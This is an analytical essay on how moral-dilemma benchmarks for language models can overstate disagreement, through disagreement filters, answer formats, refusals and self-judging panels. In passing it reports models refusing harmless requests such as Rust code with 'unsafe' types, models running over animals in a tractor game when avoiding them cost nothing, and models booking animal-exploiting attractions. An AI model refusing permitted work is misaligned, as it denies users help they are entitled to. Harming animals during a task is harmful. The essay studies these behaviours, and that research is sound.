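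The order of the options can also make models with the same values appear to disagree. Suppose one model chooses to keep a secret 60 per cent of the time in either order. Another chooses it 80 per cent of the time when it is listed first and 40 per cent when it is listed second. If the test always lists secrecy first, the models appear to be 20 points apart. Shaw and colleagues avoided this in MoralChoice by asking each question in both orders and averaging the results, which would give 60 per cent for both models in this example.

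If builders average the results across both orders of the options, a model that always picks the first option scores 50 per cent and looks undecided, although it has not responded to the dilemma. They can detect this only if they also report the results for each order.

### The form of the answer

In *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) measured how much a score depends on the form of answer a test requires. They took arguments from encyclopedia articles on moral philosophy and asked models to supply either the missing conclusion or the missing premises. The score, F1, has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of a model's claims that are correct with the share of the correct claims it finds.

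Twelve models scored between 0.39 and 0.51. They lost points for mundane reasons, such as listing several possible conclusions when the answer key had one. The researchers read Claude Opus 4.5's reasoning to check whether models were refusing to engage with theories they had been trained to reject, and found no sign of this.

The researchers then changed the instructions for five models. Telling them how many premises to list raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's score on those questions from 0.52 to 0.68, and the Claude models and Gemini 3.1 Pro improved by similar amounts. Asking for the single most likely conclusion raised GPT-5.1's score to 0.67 but lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's to 0.20. Judged on that version alone, Gemini might seem hardly able to follow a moral argument.

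With the best instructions for each model, all five scored between 0.65 and 0.68. Kierans and colleagues warn that these scores are optimistic and not a ranking, because they chose each model's best instructions after seeing the results, so the scores partly reflect luck. When every model had the same improved instructions, GPT-5.1 still led by about 0.09. Format explained most of the apparent gaps, but probably not all.

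Reconstructing an argument is a different task from choosing what to do, so these numbers don't apply to dilemmas. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) sorted the reasons that more than 50 models gave on 640 variants of the trolley problem into consequentialist reasons, which appeal to outcomes such as saving more lives, and deontological reasons, which appeal to duties and rules such as not killing. Models gave more deontological reasons when they reasoned before answering, and more consequentialist ones when they explained an answer they had already given. A benchmark that compared one model's reasoning before answering with another's explanation afterward could therefore show a philosophical difference where there was none.

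Questionnaires about general principles don't reliably predict how a model will judge concrete cases either. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, a review of the field, describes a 2024 experiment with GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. Each model was reasonably consistent within a questionnaire, but the values it endorsed in the abstract explained only 1 to 10 per cent of the variation in its judgments of concrete cases. For people, the figure was 17 to 38 per cent.

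### Skill with tools

When a model acts as an agent, its score also depends on whether it can carry out what it decides to do. *Would your AI travel agent book a bullfight?* describes one such test, in which a user enthusiastically asks for something to do at a destination, without mentioning animals, and the model searches a catalogue and makes a booking. The attraction that exploits animals, such as a bullfight in Seville, is always the closest match to the request. A program, rather than a judge model, checks what the model bought.

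Booking at random, without understanding the request, would avoid the harmful attractions 65 per cent of the time, averaged over the 13 scenarios. Nine of the ten models did significantly worse, and the best, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 64.7 per cent. A low score shows that a model books what the user seems to want, but not whether it noticed the animals and decided they mattered less, or never considered them. When two models differ, the one with the better score may care more about animals or may just be worse at matching requests.

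It can help to include a condition in which the ethical choice requires no sacrifice. *HarvestBench* (2026) uses a game to test whether models will give something up to avoid killing animals. Some models ran over animals even when avoiding them required no sacrifice. Those deaths can't reflect a judgment that the sacrifice was too great. They could reflect indifference, inattention or bad steering, but a benchmark builder can at least subtract them before measuring how much a model is willing to give up.

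### Philosophy Bench

*Philosophy Bench* (Brady and Mandel, 2026) has many of these problems. It tests what models do when following a rule leads to a worse outcome. In each of its 100 scenarios, the model is an agent with tools in a simulated workplace, such as a warehouse or a customer support desk. In one, a vice-president of sales demands confidential customer data before a deadline. In another, a doctor tries to get a minor into a cancer study by bypassing the protocol.

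For each scenario, the authors wrote descriptions of three to five possible kinds of response and gave each a score:

- +1 for a consequentialist response, which breaks the rule to get the better outcome
- −1 for a deontological response, which keeps the rule and gives up the outcome
- 0 for a compromise that both ways of thinking could accept

The benchmark marks refusals, evasions and incompetent attempts as "botched" and doesn't score them. A model's main result is the average of its remaining scores.

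An automatic check ensures that every scenario has at least one possible response scored +1 and one scored −1. Models could therefore go either way, but in a given scenario they might all choose the same way. The project's README doesn't mention Brady and Mandel testing drafts on models or keeping the scenarios that divided the models most, and it doesn't explain how they drafted or revised the scenarios. So there is no evidence that they selected for disagreement, but the question of what divides the models in their results remains.

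The Decoder reports that recent Claude models were the most deontological. Claude Opus 4.7 complied with only 24 per cent of requests that would break a duty-based rule. Grok 4.2 was the most consequentialist of the leading models and, with little moral reflection, carried out requests that others refused. OpenAI's GPT-5 models mostly avoided moral language and relied heavily on what the user wanted.

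Some of the remaining disagreement probably reflects values. Claude differed most from the other models on honesty, and in its published constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to hold standards of honesty "substantially higher" than ordinary human ones. A reader could therefore have predicted the largest difference from the constitution, which was written for another purpose.

Grok's result is harder to interpret. In both scenarios above, the user wants the rule broken. If most scenarios are like this, a model that simply does what the user asks will look consequentialist, even if it never considers consequences. Such a model might keep the rule just as readily if the user asked it to.

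### Judges that are also contestants

Three models, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, decide by majority vote which of the prepared descriptions fits a response. Brady and Mandel hide the scores and the scenario author's notes on how to judge, so the judges cannot look up which response counts as deontological. But the benchmark also tests these three models, so each casts one of the three votes on its own responses.

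That vote matters only when the other two judges disagree. Suppose they disagree on 20 of the 100 scenarios. If Opus 4.7's vote moved all 20 of its own responses from +1 to −1, its average would fall by 0.4, a large change on a scale from −1 to +1. The real effect is probably far smaller, since few responses can be read in such opposite ways. Anyone with the individual votes could check by comparing how each judge scores its own responses with how the other two score them.

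Majority voting also corrects fewer mistakes if the judges tend to make the same ones. If each judge misreads 10 per cent of responses and their mistakes are independent, at least two of the three will be wrong on only 2.8 per cent. If they all misread the same responses, the majority is wrong on 10 per cent.

Models can still judge reasonably well when they are also being evaluated. In *EigenBench*, models judge one another's responses against a written set of values, and a weighted average of these judgments gives each model its score. The results closely matched human judgments of the same models. For Philosophy Bench, a similar comparison with human readers would be more informative than adding a fourth model to the panel.

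Choosing a single judge carefully may not be enough. Kierans and colleagues picked Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models they tested, because it agreed best with a human reader. The agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also based this choice on answers from just two models, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-30B. They have no evidence that the judge was unfair, but say it might be harsher on borderline answers phrased in other models' styles.

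### Refusals as missing data

A refusal leaves a gap in the data, and the gaps can change a model's average without any change in its views. Suppose a model answers all 100 scenarios in Philosophy Bench, 50 at −1 and 50 at +1. Its average is 0. Its developer then makes it more cautious, and it refuses 30 of the scenarios in which it used to break the rule. It now has 50 answers at −1 and 20 at +1:

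(−50 + 20) / 70 ≈ −0.43

The model now looks clearly deontological, although every answer it still gives is the same as before.

Brady and Mandel anticipated this and also report an engagement-weighted average, which multiplies the ordinary average by the share of scenarios the model did not botch. Here it is −0.43 × 0.7 = −0.30. This weighting is equivalent to scoring every botched scenario as 0. If S is the sum of the scores, N the number of scenarios and B the number botched, the ordinary average is S/(N − B) and the share not botched is (N − B)/N, so their product is S/N.

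In other words, the weighting treats a refusal like a compromise. This pulls the result towards the middle, but it doesn't recover the original 0. Other assumptions about the 30 refusals give very different results:

| How the 30 refusals count | Average |
|---|---|
| Left out | −0.43 |
| As compromises (engagement weighting) | −0.30 |
| As keeping the rule | −0.60 |
| As breaking the rule | 0 |

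The last two rows give the lowest and highest averages the model could have had if it had answered every scenario. A model that answered all 100 scenarios, 65 at −1 and 35 at +1, would also average −0.30, so we can't use the weighted score to tell this firm but modest preference for rules from an even split with 30 refusals.

The choice of assumption matters partly because refusals are related to how the model would have answered. Models tend to refuse requests that look harmful or dishonest, and those are the requests on which a consequentialist answer breaks a rule. If the model had instead refused 15 scenarios of each kind, both averages would have stayed at 0.

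Even a few gaps can matter. The Decoder reports an error rate of 12.8 per cent for the GPT-5 family, the lowest of any model family. If this is the share of botched scenarios, the engagement-weighted average of a typical GPT-5 model could be off by up to 0.128 in either direction. Two models with that many gaps would have to differ by more than about 0.26 to rule out the gaps as the cause without further assumptions.

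Refusals also complicate the finding that Gemini 3.1 Pro was the easiest model to steer. Its answers moved the most under instructions to reason in a deontological or consequentialist way, but either kind of instruction also made it refuse more often. In the example above, 30 extra refusals moved the average from 0 to −0.43, and refusals could also explain some of Gemini's apparent shift. Comparing its answers only on scenarios that it answered under both sets of instructions would be a better test, though an imperfect one, because those scenarios may be the less sensitive ones.

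The "botched" label also covers both models that refuse on principle and models that cannot work the customer database, so the botch rate alone can't separate a cautious policy from poor tool use. Refusals are hard to classify too, because declining may be what the rule requires, as when a user asks an agent to leak confidential data. The judges then have to decide whether the model kept the rule, which scores −1, or merely refused, which scores nothing.

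Some tests avoid gaps by forcing a choice. In MoralChoice, Shaw and colleagues limited the models to a few characters of output and read off the probabilities of "A" and "B". *Jev Meets the Trolley Problem* (Landes, 2026) tested 14 "decision models" on 5,240 setups of the problem. These are a new type of model that returns a choice and a probability instead of text. Forcing a choice produces complete data, but for a chatbot that would normally refuse, it also records a preference that users would never see.

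### The same facts with the user on the other side

*Add A/B framing stability benchmark* (Brady, 2026) added a second set of scenarios, made up of 100 mirror pairs, that can help separate a model's own leanings from its willingness to follow the user. Both scenarios in a pair have the same facts, tools and possible responses, but the user argues for one defensible option in the first and for the opposite option in the second. The pairs cover five conflicts: care against impartiality, autonomy against paternalism, justice against mercy, integrity against compromise, and the duties of a role against personal conscience.

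Suppose a customer asks for a refund one day after the deadline because she was in hospital. A model acting as the agent handles the request twice, once with a manager who wants to make an exception and once with a manager who wants to treat all customers alike. Mercy scores +1 and strict equal treatment scores −1. Half the sum of the two scores measures the model's own lean, and half the difference measures how far it follows the manager.

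| Model | Manager argues for mercy | Manager argues for equal treatment | Own lean | Follows the manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient | +1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Strict | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Lenient | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |

A test with only the first version would put the obedient and strict models at opposite extremes and show no difference between the obedient and lenient ones. A test with only the second version would put the obedient and lenient models at opposite extremes and show no difference between the obedient and strict ones. A test with both versions would distinguish all three models.

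A disagreement filter that uses only one version of each dilemma cannot separate disagreement about ethics from disagreement about whether to defer to the user. If its panel includes one obedient model and one strict model, it will keep many scenarios in which the user argues for leniency and drop the matching versions in which the user argues for strictness. The test will then seem to show a sharp disagreement about leniency.

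A model that follows the user may still have values. When both options are defensible, a model might reasonably leave the decision to the person responsible for it. The pairs measure deference, but whether deference is a fault depends on the situation.

Brady's first version, with 30 pairs, sorted the results into "flipped", "productive-stable" and "frozen-stable". Judging by the names, the last category is for models that respond the same way to both users because they fail to act for either. Without such a category, a model that refused everything would look consistent. A program also checks each pair. It checks, for example, that the user argues for the intended side and that both versions offer the same responses. All 100 pairs passed. These checks probably miss some pairs in which one user makes a better case, which would look like a lean in the model.

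In some of the new scenarios, the agent has to act and then notify someone or update a record, so Brady added tools for this and raised the step limit from 8 to 12 for the new scenarios. Under a tighter limit, a model that reads every file before acting might run out of steps before it tells anyone, and the judges could mistake its thoroughness for secrecy.

The mirror pairs can't show how much of Grok's result comes from obedience, because Brady deliberately left out the conflict between duties and outcomes, which the main benchmark already covers. Mirrored versions of the original 100 scenarios, in which the user insists on keeping the rule, would test this more directly.

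### When a few dilemmas carry the result

Psychologists have already had to correct a well-known finding about human moral judgment because of a few unsuitable dilemmas. In 2001, Joshua Greene and colleagues studied how people respond to "personal" harm, such as pushing someone off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley, and to "impersonal" harm, such as diverting the trolley with a switch. People who approved of personal harm took longer to answer than people who disapproved. Greene's team took this as evidence that approving requires deliberate reasoning to overcome a quick emotional reaction.

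McGuire, Langdon and colleagues (2009), in *A reanalysis of the personal/impersonal distinction in moral psychology research*, examined the dilemmas one by one. When they removed those in which fewer than 5 per cent of people approved of the harmful action, the effect disappeared. In several dilemmas, the harm had no good justification, so nearly everyone rejected it quickly. Those quick rejections lowered the average time for disapproval and made approval look slow by comparison.

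In *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction*, Greene (2009) accepted that the effect was an artifact but argued that his broader theory rested on other evidence. In a 2008 experiment, he and his colleagues had used only dilemmas that reliably divided people and in which the harm clearly served a purpose. They gave participants a second mental task while they judged the dilemmas. This slowed judgments that approved of the harm but not judgments that rejected it, and an analysis by dilemma gave the same result. Here, choosing divisive dilemmas removed the source of the original error. It could not have produced the new result by itself, because the experiment compared responses to the same kind of dilemma with and without the extra task.

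An average in an AI benchmark can hide a similar problem. Suppose two models' average scores differ by 0.2 on Philosophy Bench's scale. They could differ slightly in outlook across all 100 scenarios. Or they could agree on 90 and give opposite answers, 2 points apart, on the other 10, which also averages out to 0.2. If those 10 all involve the same awkward database tool, the result may have little to do with duty and consequences.

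Publishing the scores for each scenario would let readers distinguish these cases. Deleting the 10 scenarios with the largest gaps would bias the comparison, because it would shrink the difference between any two models, just as a disagreement filter enlarges it. McGuire and colleagues were studying an effect on people's response times, and they avoided this problem by using people's verdicts to decide which dilemmas to remove. For a benchmark, before seeing any model's answers, a reviewer could mark the scenarios that depend on an awkward tool, then compare the models with and without those scenarios.

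## How far apart are models on dilemmas not chosen to divide them?

In two 2026 studies that chose dilemmas without checking whether models disagree on them, pairs of leading models gave the same verdict about nine times out of ten. Other tests that chose dilemmas this way found very large differences between models, though these differences can depend heavily on a few lines of instructions.

People chose the topics and wording of every set compared here, so none is neutral. But nothing in the published methods suggests that anyone kept or dropped a scenario because a panel of models disagreed on it.

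### Agreement on verdicts

In *Auditing the Ethical Logic of Generative AI Models*, Neuman, Coleman and colleagues (2025) put six dilemmas to seven models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Perplexity, Claude 3.5, Gemini 2, Mistral 7B and DeepSeek R1. They wrote new dilemmas because models have been trained on so much text about the classic ones. Most had four options. One dilemma was about a refugee in great danger, and another was about risky surgery on a very ill child. All seven models chose the same option in one dilemma, six of the seven did in three others, and five did in another. The models split four to three on the remaining dilemma, which was about a starving outpost.

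Neuman and colleagues conclude that the models generally converge, but the agreement looks weaker if we count pairs. Seven models form 21 pairs, which gives 126 comparisons across the six dilemmas. Both models in the pair chose the same option in 85 of these comparisons, or 67 per cent. Gemini 2 accounts for much of the disagreement, since it was in the minority on three dilemmas. The other six models agree with one another 79 per cent of the time. Six dilemmas are too few to estimate either percentage precisely.

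The audit also had GPT-4o rate how much each model emphasized care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Neuman and colleagues concluded that the models were almost identical because their ratings had a cosine similarity close to 1, the maximum. But all the ratings lie between 65 and 92, and any two lists of numbers in that range have a cosine similarity close to 1. A model with the same five ratings as GPT-4o, but in reverse order of priority, would still have a similarity of 0.98 to GPT-4o.

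*Agreement Is Not Alignment* offers stronger evidence, with newer models and more cases. It took 100 items from each of the five parts of the ETHICS collection, choosing short, clear ones that depend on moral considerations rather than on facts or word cues. On average, any two of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 gave the same verdict 91.2 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the human annotators, who agreed with one another 88.1 per cent of the time. The models agreed less about reasons. On the items about justice, where they had to pick one reason, two models picked the same one 76 per cent of the time. Choosing clear items probably raised agreement on verdicts, so models may differ more on less clear cases.

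### Shared mistakes

Models may agree partly because their developers trained them on much the same text. This is easier to study with questions that have known answers, because researchers can check whether models make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer. This was more common among accurate models. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

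*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 questions, and all 37 got the same 160 wrong. Each of those 160 questions had nine wrong answers. If the models had picked among these at random, about 23 per cent of models would have chosen the most popular one. The actual share was spread roughly evenly between 23 and 100 per cent across the questions, which implies an average of about 61 per cent. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this agreement, since good models would be marked wrong for giving the same right answer.

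If moral verdicts are correlated in the same way, agreement among three models is much weaker evidence for their verdict than agreement among three independent judges would be.

### A game with very large differences

In *HarvestBench*, a model runs two tractors that harvest corn on a family farm, while an autopilot steers. When an animal blocks the way, the tractor stops and the model can drive over the animal for no extra fuel, swerve around it, usually for 2 extra units, or use more fuel to avoid the pasture altogether. A program counts the results, so no judge model is involved.

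Nine models each played 30 shifts driving a tractor. GPT-5.6 Terra ran over 0.4 per cent of the animals it met, and GPT-4o mini ran over 98.8 per cent. Every model avoided at least 99 per cent of the rocks, which damage the tractor, so they could all use the controls.

The researchers don't seem to have tuned the game to separate models. Swerving uses more fuel the longer the detour is. About 73 per cent of detours use 2 extra units and 22 per cent use none, and the tractors carry plenty of fuel. In a side experiment the researchers raised the extra fuel to as much as 8 units, and stopped there because hitting a rock uses 10. They did choose models with a wide range of abilities, which may have widened the spread of results. The two models with no reasoning mode have the two highest kill rates.

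The briefing matters more than the prices. It states that the crew will be scored on crops, teamwork and morality, and leaves "morality" undefined. It also has a section headed "Controls", with four bullet points left over from an earlier version of the game in which models steered the tractors themselves. The researchers later deleted this section and ran most of the models again. They also tested a briefing that kept the section but didn't mention morality. Six models with a reasoning mode have usable results under all three:

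| Briefing | Lowest and highest kill rate | Average gap between two models |
|---|---|---|
| Morality and "Controls" (main results) | 0.4% and 39% | 14 points |
| Morality, without "Controls" | 0% and 4% | 2 points |
| "Controls", without morality | 85% and 100% | 7 points |

(The gaps are calculated from the published rates, with repeated runs averaged.)

Adding four bullet points that never mention animals therefore removes most of the spread among these six models. Text of the same length without any rules did not have this effect. GPT-4o mini drove over about 99 per cent of the animals under all three briefings, so it looks like an extreme outlier under the first two and similar to the other models under the third.

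The researchers kept the longer briefing for their main results, arguing that real agents also receive statements of values mixed with operating instructions. That is a fair reason, and they had also used that briefing first. But they already knew that three of the models became indistinguishable under the shorter one. Readers who want to know how much models differ in how they treat animals need both sets of results.

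Some findings suggest that models converge even here. In the tractor test, all nine models killed wild animals more often than farmed ones. In a 12-scenario version of the travel-booking test by the same group, CaML (Compassion Aligned Machine Learning), every leading model tested booked the harmful attraction more than half the time. The models also rank differently on the two tests. Of the four models that took both, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on the travel test and worst on the tractor test.

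### Conflicts from real life

*Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) used 10,826 posts from an internet forum where people ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. The researchers dropped posts that were very short, deleted or unpopular, without using any model to make the selection. Seven models, including GPT-4, Claude Haiku and several small open ones, chose among the forum's five verdicts. The researchers report low agreement between models. Each model gave fairly consistent verdicts when asked again, so sampling noise is unlikely to be the main cause of the disagreement.

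These models are now old, but in the same two researchers' 2026 study, each pair of four newer models still disagreed on between 23 and 37 per cent of such conflicts. Models may disagree more about everyday quarrels than about textbook cases.

People don't often bring such conflicts to chatbots. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) examined the opening requests of 10,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use. Only 92 asked for personal advice, and 23 of those contained a conflict between values. This count is deliberately low, because it leaves out conflicts that come up later in a conversation or while a model is helping with a task such as planning a trip.

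*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) also used WildChat. Six models labelled conversations for several categories of harmful content. With a one-paragraph definition of each category, models disagreed on 2 to 66 conversations per 1,000, depending on the model and the category. With long definitions that spelled out the exceptions, such as fiction with no real target, the stronger models disagreed on fewer than 3 per 1,000. So much of the apparent disagreement about harm came from vague definitions. Labelling is easier than giving moral advice, though, and most of the conversations were clear-cut.

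No study seems to have measured how often several current models give different advice on a random sample of users' real moral questions, which is the figure most users would want.

### The same five models on all the scenarios and on the disputed ones

The most direct evidence about exaggeration comes from *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026), which tested whether models change their moral verdicts when they reason before answering. Madur wrote 100 scenarios, including trolley problems, harmless taboos and current controversies such as gene editing. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5 judged each scenario three times, choosing between two verdicts, and Madur used each model's majority verdict.

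The models were unanimous on 79 scenarios and split on 21. Madur reports results for the full set and for the disputed part:

| | All 100 scenarios | The 21 disputed ones |
|---|---|---|
| Two models give different verdicts | 10% | 46% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.78 | 0.08 |

The first row is calculated from Madur's averages. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement. It equals 1 if all the models agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance.

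A benchmark made of only the 21 disputed scenarios would have a disagreement rate about 4.8 times (100/21) that of the full set, because the other 79 scenarios contain no disagreement.

Removing the unanimous scenarios forces alpha to be low, so the value of 0.08 is not evidence that the models answered hard cases at random. In the scenarios that remain, disagreement among five models has to lie between 40 per cent (every split four to one) and 60 per cent (every split three to two), so alpha cannot be higher than about 0.2. Madur acknowledges that the contrast is partly true by definition. The average disagreement of 46 per cent implies that one model disagreed with the other four in about 15 of the 21 scenarios.

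Madur then reran the scenarios with the models' reasoning modes switched on. On the 21 disputed scenarios, disagreement fell from 46 to 33 per cent. On the 79 unanimous ones, it rose from zero to about 2 per cent, because four of them now each had one dissenting model. Over the whole set, it fell only slightly, from 9.7 to about 8.5 per cent.

Madur cautiously suggests that reasoning brings models closer together on hard cases. Selection alone could produce much the same pattern, since chance disagreements tend to disappear in a second run and unanimous scenarios can only gain dissenters. The verdicts were fairly stable, and no model changed its answer between repeats on more than 7 of the 100 scenarios, but a few changes among the disputed 21 would be enough to affect the result. A second run without reasoning would show how much of the fall in disagreement came from selection.

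In the second run, disagreement was about four times as high on the disputed scenarios as on the full set, down from nearly five times. This is probably the better estimate because it excludes the answers used to select the disputed scenarios.

Counting variants separately also affects the measured rate of disagreement. Half of Madur's scenarios are variants of 20 situations, reworded or with a different age, nationality or religion. If we count each situation once, the models split on at least one version of 19 out of 70, or 27 per cent, compared with 21 per cent of the scenarios.

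A filter can also select questions on which models agree. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) tested whether nine models give in when someone pushes them to change an answer. On factual questions, they gave in more readily to pressure towards the right answer than towards the wrong one, by a ratio of 1.58. On moral questions the ratio was 1.04, so the direction hardly mattered. The researchers then kept only the questions on which at least seven of the nine models had first given the same answer. The ratios became 1.77 and 0.94, so contested questions had not caused the difference between factual and moral questions.

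*Value Compass Benchmarks* and a paper by Duan and colleagues also compare ordinary questions, on which models look similar, with questions adapted to the models, on which they differ more. However, the adapted questions were not selected from the ordinary ones. Duan and colleagues start from broad topics such as renewable energy and search for recent or regional controversies, such as the California wildfires. The larger differences could therefore come from the new subjects as well as from the search for disagreement.

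### Why the percentages can't be ranked

It is tempting to line up the results and see which kind of dilemma divides models most:

| Study | Cases | Models | Difference between two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuman and colleagues | 6 new dilemmas, usually four options | 7 | 33% of choices |
| *Agreement Is Not Alignment* | 500 items from ETHICS | 3 | 9% of verdicts |
| Madur | 100 scenarios, two verdicts | 5 | 10% of verdicts |
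| *HarvestBench* | Animals in the way of a tractor | 9 | 41 points in kill rate |

The two agreement rates are not directly comparable, because the 2025 audit gave models four options and Madur's study gave them two. Models that answer at random agree half the time when there are two options and a quarter of the time when there are four. If we assume that all four options are equally attractive and correct for chance, the audit's 67 per cent agreement is equivalent to about 78 per cent on a test with two options. This is closer to the 90 per cent in Madur's study, but the audit's models were also older and included one with only 7 billion parameters.

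An example from Sachdeva and van Nuenen shows how much the answer format matters. A woman refuses to go into a shop to buy emergency contraception for her anxious sister. The seven models gave four different verdicts: the woman was at fault, her sister was, both were, or neither was. Only 3 of the 21 pairs of models (14 per cent) agreed. If the test had asked only whether the woman was at fault, the same verdicts would have put 9 pairs (43 per cent) in agreement.

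Studies also vary in which behaviour they count as a difference between models. Jalal-Kamali gave six models 100 requests involving a conflict of values. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied fully with all of them and Claude Opus 4.7 with 35, mostly because Opus replied to 60 with a clarifying question. A test that forced both models to choose an option would not show this difference and might show no other.

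*MOREBENCH* and the benchmark by Hao and colleagues test moral reasoning by checking how many of the expected considerations a response covers. They don't measure disagreement between models, because two models can recommend opposite actions and get the same score.

### How large can the exaggeration be?

If the builders of a benchmark publish how many scenarios they started with and how many they kept, readers can work out an upper limit. Call the share kept k, and let d be the average disagreement on a set of scenarios. Then

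d(all) = k × d(kept) + (1 − k) × d(dropped)

If a benchmark keeps a fraction k of its scenarios, average disagreement across all of them, d(all), is at least k × d(kept), because disagreement on the dropped scenarios cannot be negative. Filtering can therefore multiply the rate by at most 1/k. *Me, Myself, and π* kept 196 of 750 dilemmas, so its filter could have raised average disagreement by a factor of at most 3.8. This limit covers only the over-representation of dilemmas that divide models, and sampling noise can push the reported figure higher.

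The real factor is often well below the limit, especially with a strict filter. If Madur had kept only the scenarios that split the models three to two, about 6 of the 100, the limit would be about 17. But disagreement on those scenarios would be 60 per cent, only about six times the rate for the full set.

For current leading models and dilemmas written by a researcher, dropping the unanimous scenarios seems to multiply disagreement by about four or five. This estimate rests on one person's 100 scenarios. Another hundred might easily have included 15 or 28 disputed ones, which would have made the factor for the first run 6.7 or 3.6. Zhang and colleagues' comparison with random scenarios gives a similar factor, 3.4, but for a different outcome, the share of scenarios on which at least one OpenAI model fails its spec.

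None of these factors applies to ordinary chatbot use, where the rate of disagreement is unknown. If two models gave opposite advice on half of the 23 value conflicts in the WildChat sample and agreed on everything else, they would differ on about 0.1 per cent of opening requests. A rate of 46 per cent on a filtered benchmark would then overstate their disagreement on those requests by a factor of about 400.

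## When is it right to select for disagreement?

A filter can be a sensible tool even if it could overstate ordinary disagreement by a factor of 400. Its defenders usually accept that it exaggerates, but they want to find faults or tell similar models apart, and random sampling is inefficient for both.

### The case for selection

Scenarios that every model answers the same way cost as much to run as any others, but they don't show how the models differ. The waste is greatest when experts have to read the answers. If two models disagree on 10 per cent of the pool, an ethicist who studies 100 random scenarios will find only about 10 disagreements to explain. Selecting only scenarios on which the models disagree could raise that to 100.

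In *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022) tested which of nine older language models came closest to people's sense of how likely a sentence is. They showed 100 people pairs of eight-word sentences and asked which one they would be more likely to come across. When the pairs were drawn at random from Reddit, the models mostly rated the same sentence as more likely and predicted people's choices about equally well. Even a simple table of how often one word follows another did quite well. When the researchers instead searched for pairs of real sentences on which two models disagreed, they found many significant differences in how well the models predicted people's choices, with GPT-2 and RoBERTa closest to people.

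Zhang and colleagues also argue that disagreement can be a sign of a fault in the document that models are trained to follow. If a developer trains several models to follow the same document and they still respond very differently to a request, the document may be contradictory or vague on that point, so that training pushed the models in different directions. Someone who wants to repair the document should then start with the requests that divide the models.

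### Do disagreements reveal faults in a model spec?

Zhang and colleagues tested this argument with the compliance checks in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, which used OpenAI's model spec of April 2025. Three judge models (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) each received the whole spec, explained which principles applied, and then voted on an answer. The majority vote decided the result.

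The researchers were most interested in scenarios where all five OpenAI models failed. If five varied answers all break the rules, there may be no answer that follows them.

All five models failed on 1.1 per cent of random scenarios from the pool and 5.1 per cent of those that divided the OpenAI models, a 4.6-fold rise. All five passed on 76.1 per cent of the random scenarios and 17.9 per cent of the divisive ones. On the remaining 77 per cent of the divisive scenarios, some models passed and others failed. When the researchers grouped scenarios by how much the OpenAI models disagreed, the share on which all five failed ranged from 0.7 per cent in the least divisive group to 9.7 per cent in the most divisive.

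Selecting for disagreement helps reviewers find scenarios on which all five models fail. A reviewer would have to read about 91 random scenarios to find one, but only about 20 of those that divided the OpenAI models, and about 10 from the most divisive group.

It is harder to show that the spec is to blame. Among scenarios that at least one model failed, all five failed 4.6 per cent in the random sample (1.1/23.9) and 6.2 per cent in the sample that divided the OpenAI models (5.1/82.1). All five failed only 11 and 51 scenarios respectively, so the difference could easily be chance. Most of the 4.6-fold rise in scenarios that all five failed therefore comes from a general rise in failures. Zhang and colleagues could fairly reply that the percentage should have fallen, because more varied answers give more chances for one of them to pass. This suggests that some requests have no compliant answer.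 But a very pushy request could also lead five models to fail in five different ways, even under a perfectly clear spec.

The judges are another weak point. Across 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1 per cent as problematic, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5 per cent and o3 35.5 per cent. Any two judges agreed on 72 per cent of answers on average. If they had flagged answers at random, at their average rate of 40 per cent, they would have agreed on 52 per cent. Fleiss' kappa, a common measure of agreement, shows how far the judges got from chance towards perfect agreement:

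(0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.42

This is usually called moderate. The results also depend heavily on how the votes are combined. If one judge's objection is enough to fail an answer, the share of the most divisive scenarios on which all five models fail rises from 9.7 to 49.4 per cent. Such failures are concentrated in divisive scenarios under either rule, so that pattern is more trustworthy than the failure rate itself.

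In one disputed case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model listed other topics. One judge, o3, passed the answer because it contained nothing false, while another, Claude 4 Sonnet, failed it for leaving out well-established science. Zhang and colleagues checked such disputes and attributed most of them to different readings of the spec rather than carelessness. This supports their view that the spec is ambiguous, but it also means the failure rates depend on how judges interpret it.

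Some of the researchers' interpretations are hard to test. When a user asked how to build self-defence tools, all five models refused to explain how to make a gun from household items. The judges passed all five answers, although some suggested safer alternatives and others only refused. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the spec lacks the detail to tell better answers from worse ones. But if five failures show that the spec contradicts itself and five passes show that it is too vague, hardly any result on a divisive scenario can be evidence in the spec's favour. A developer may also leave some choices open on purpose.

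Other disagreements have causes outside the spec. Claude 4 Opus refused to outline a study plan for synthetic biology because Anthropic had added a separate safety filter that Claude 4 Sonnet did not have. Several large models refused to write code using "unsafe" types, a standard feature of the Rust programming language, while smaller models correctly treated the request as harmless. The disagreement exposed real faults in both cases, but these faults can occur without a contradiction in a spec. Zhang and colleagues accept that gaps in the spec may not be the only cause.

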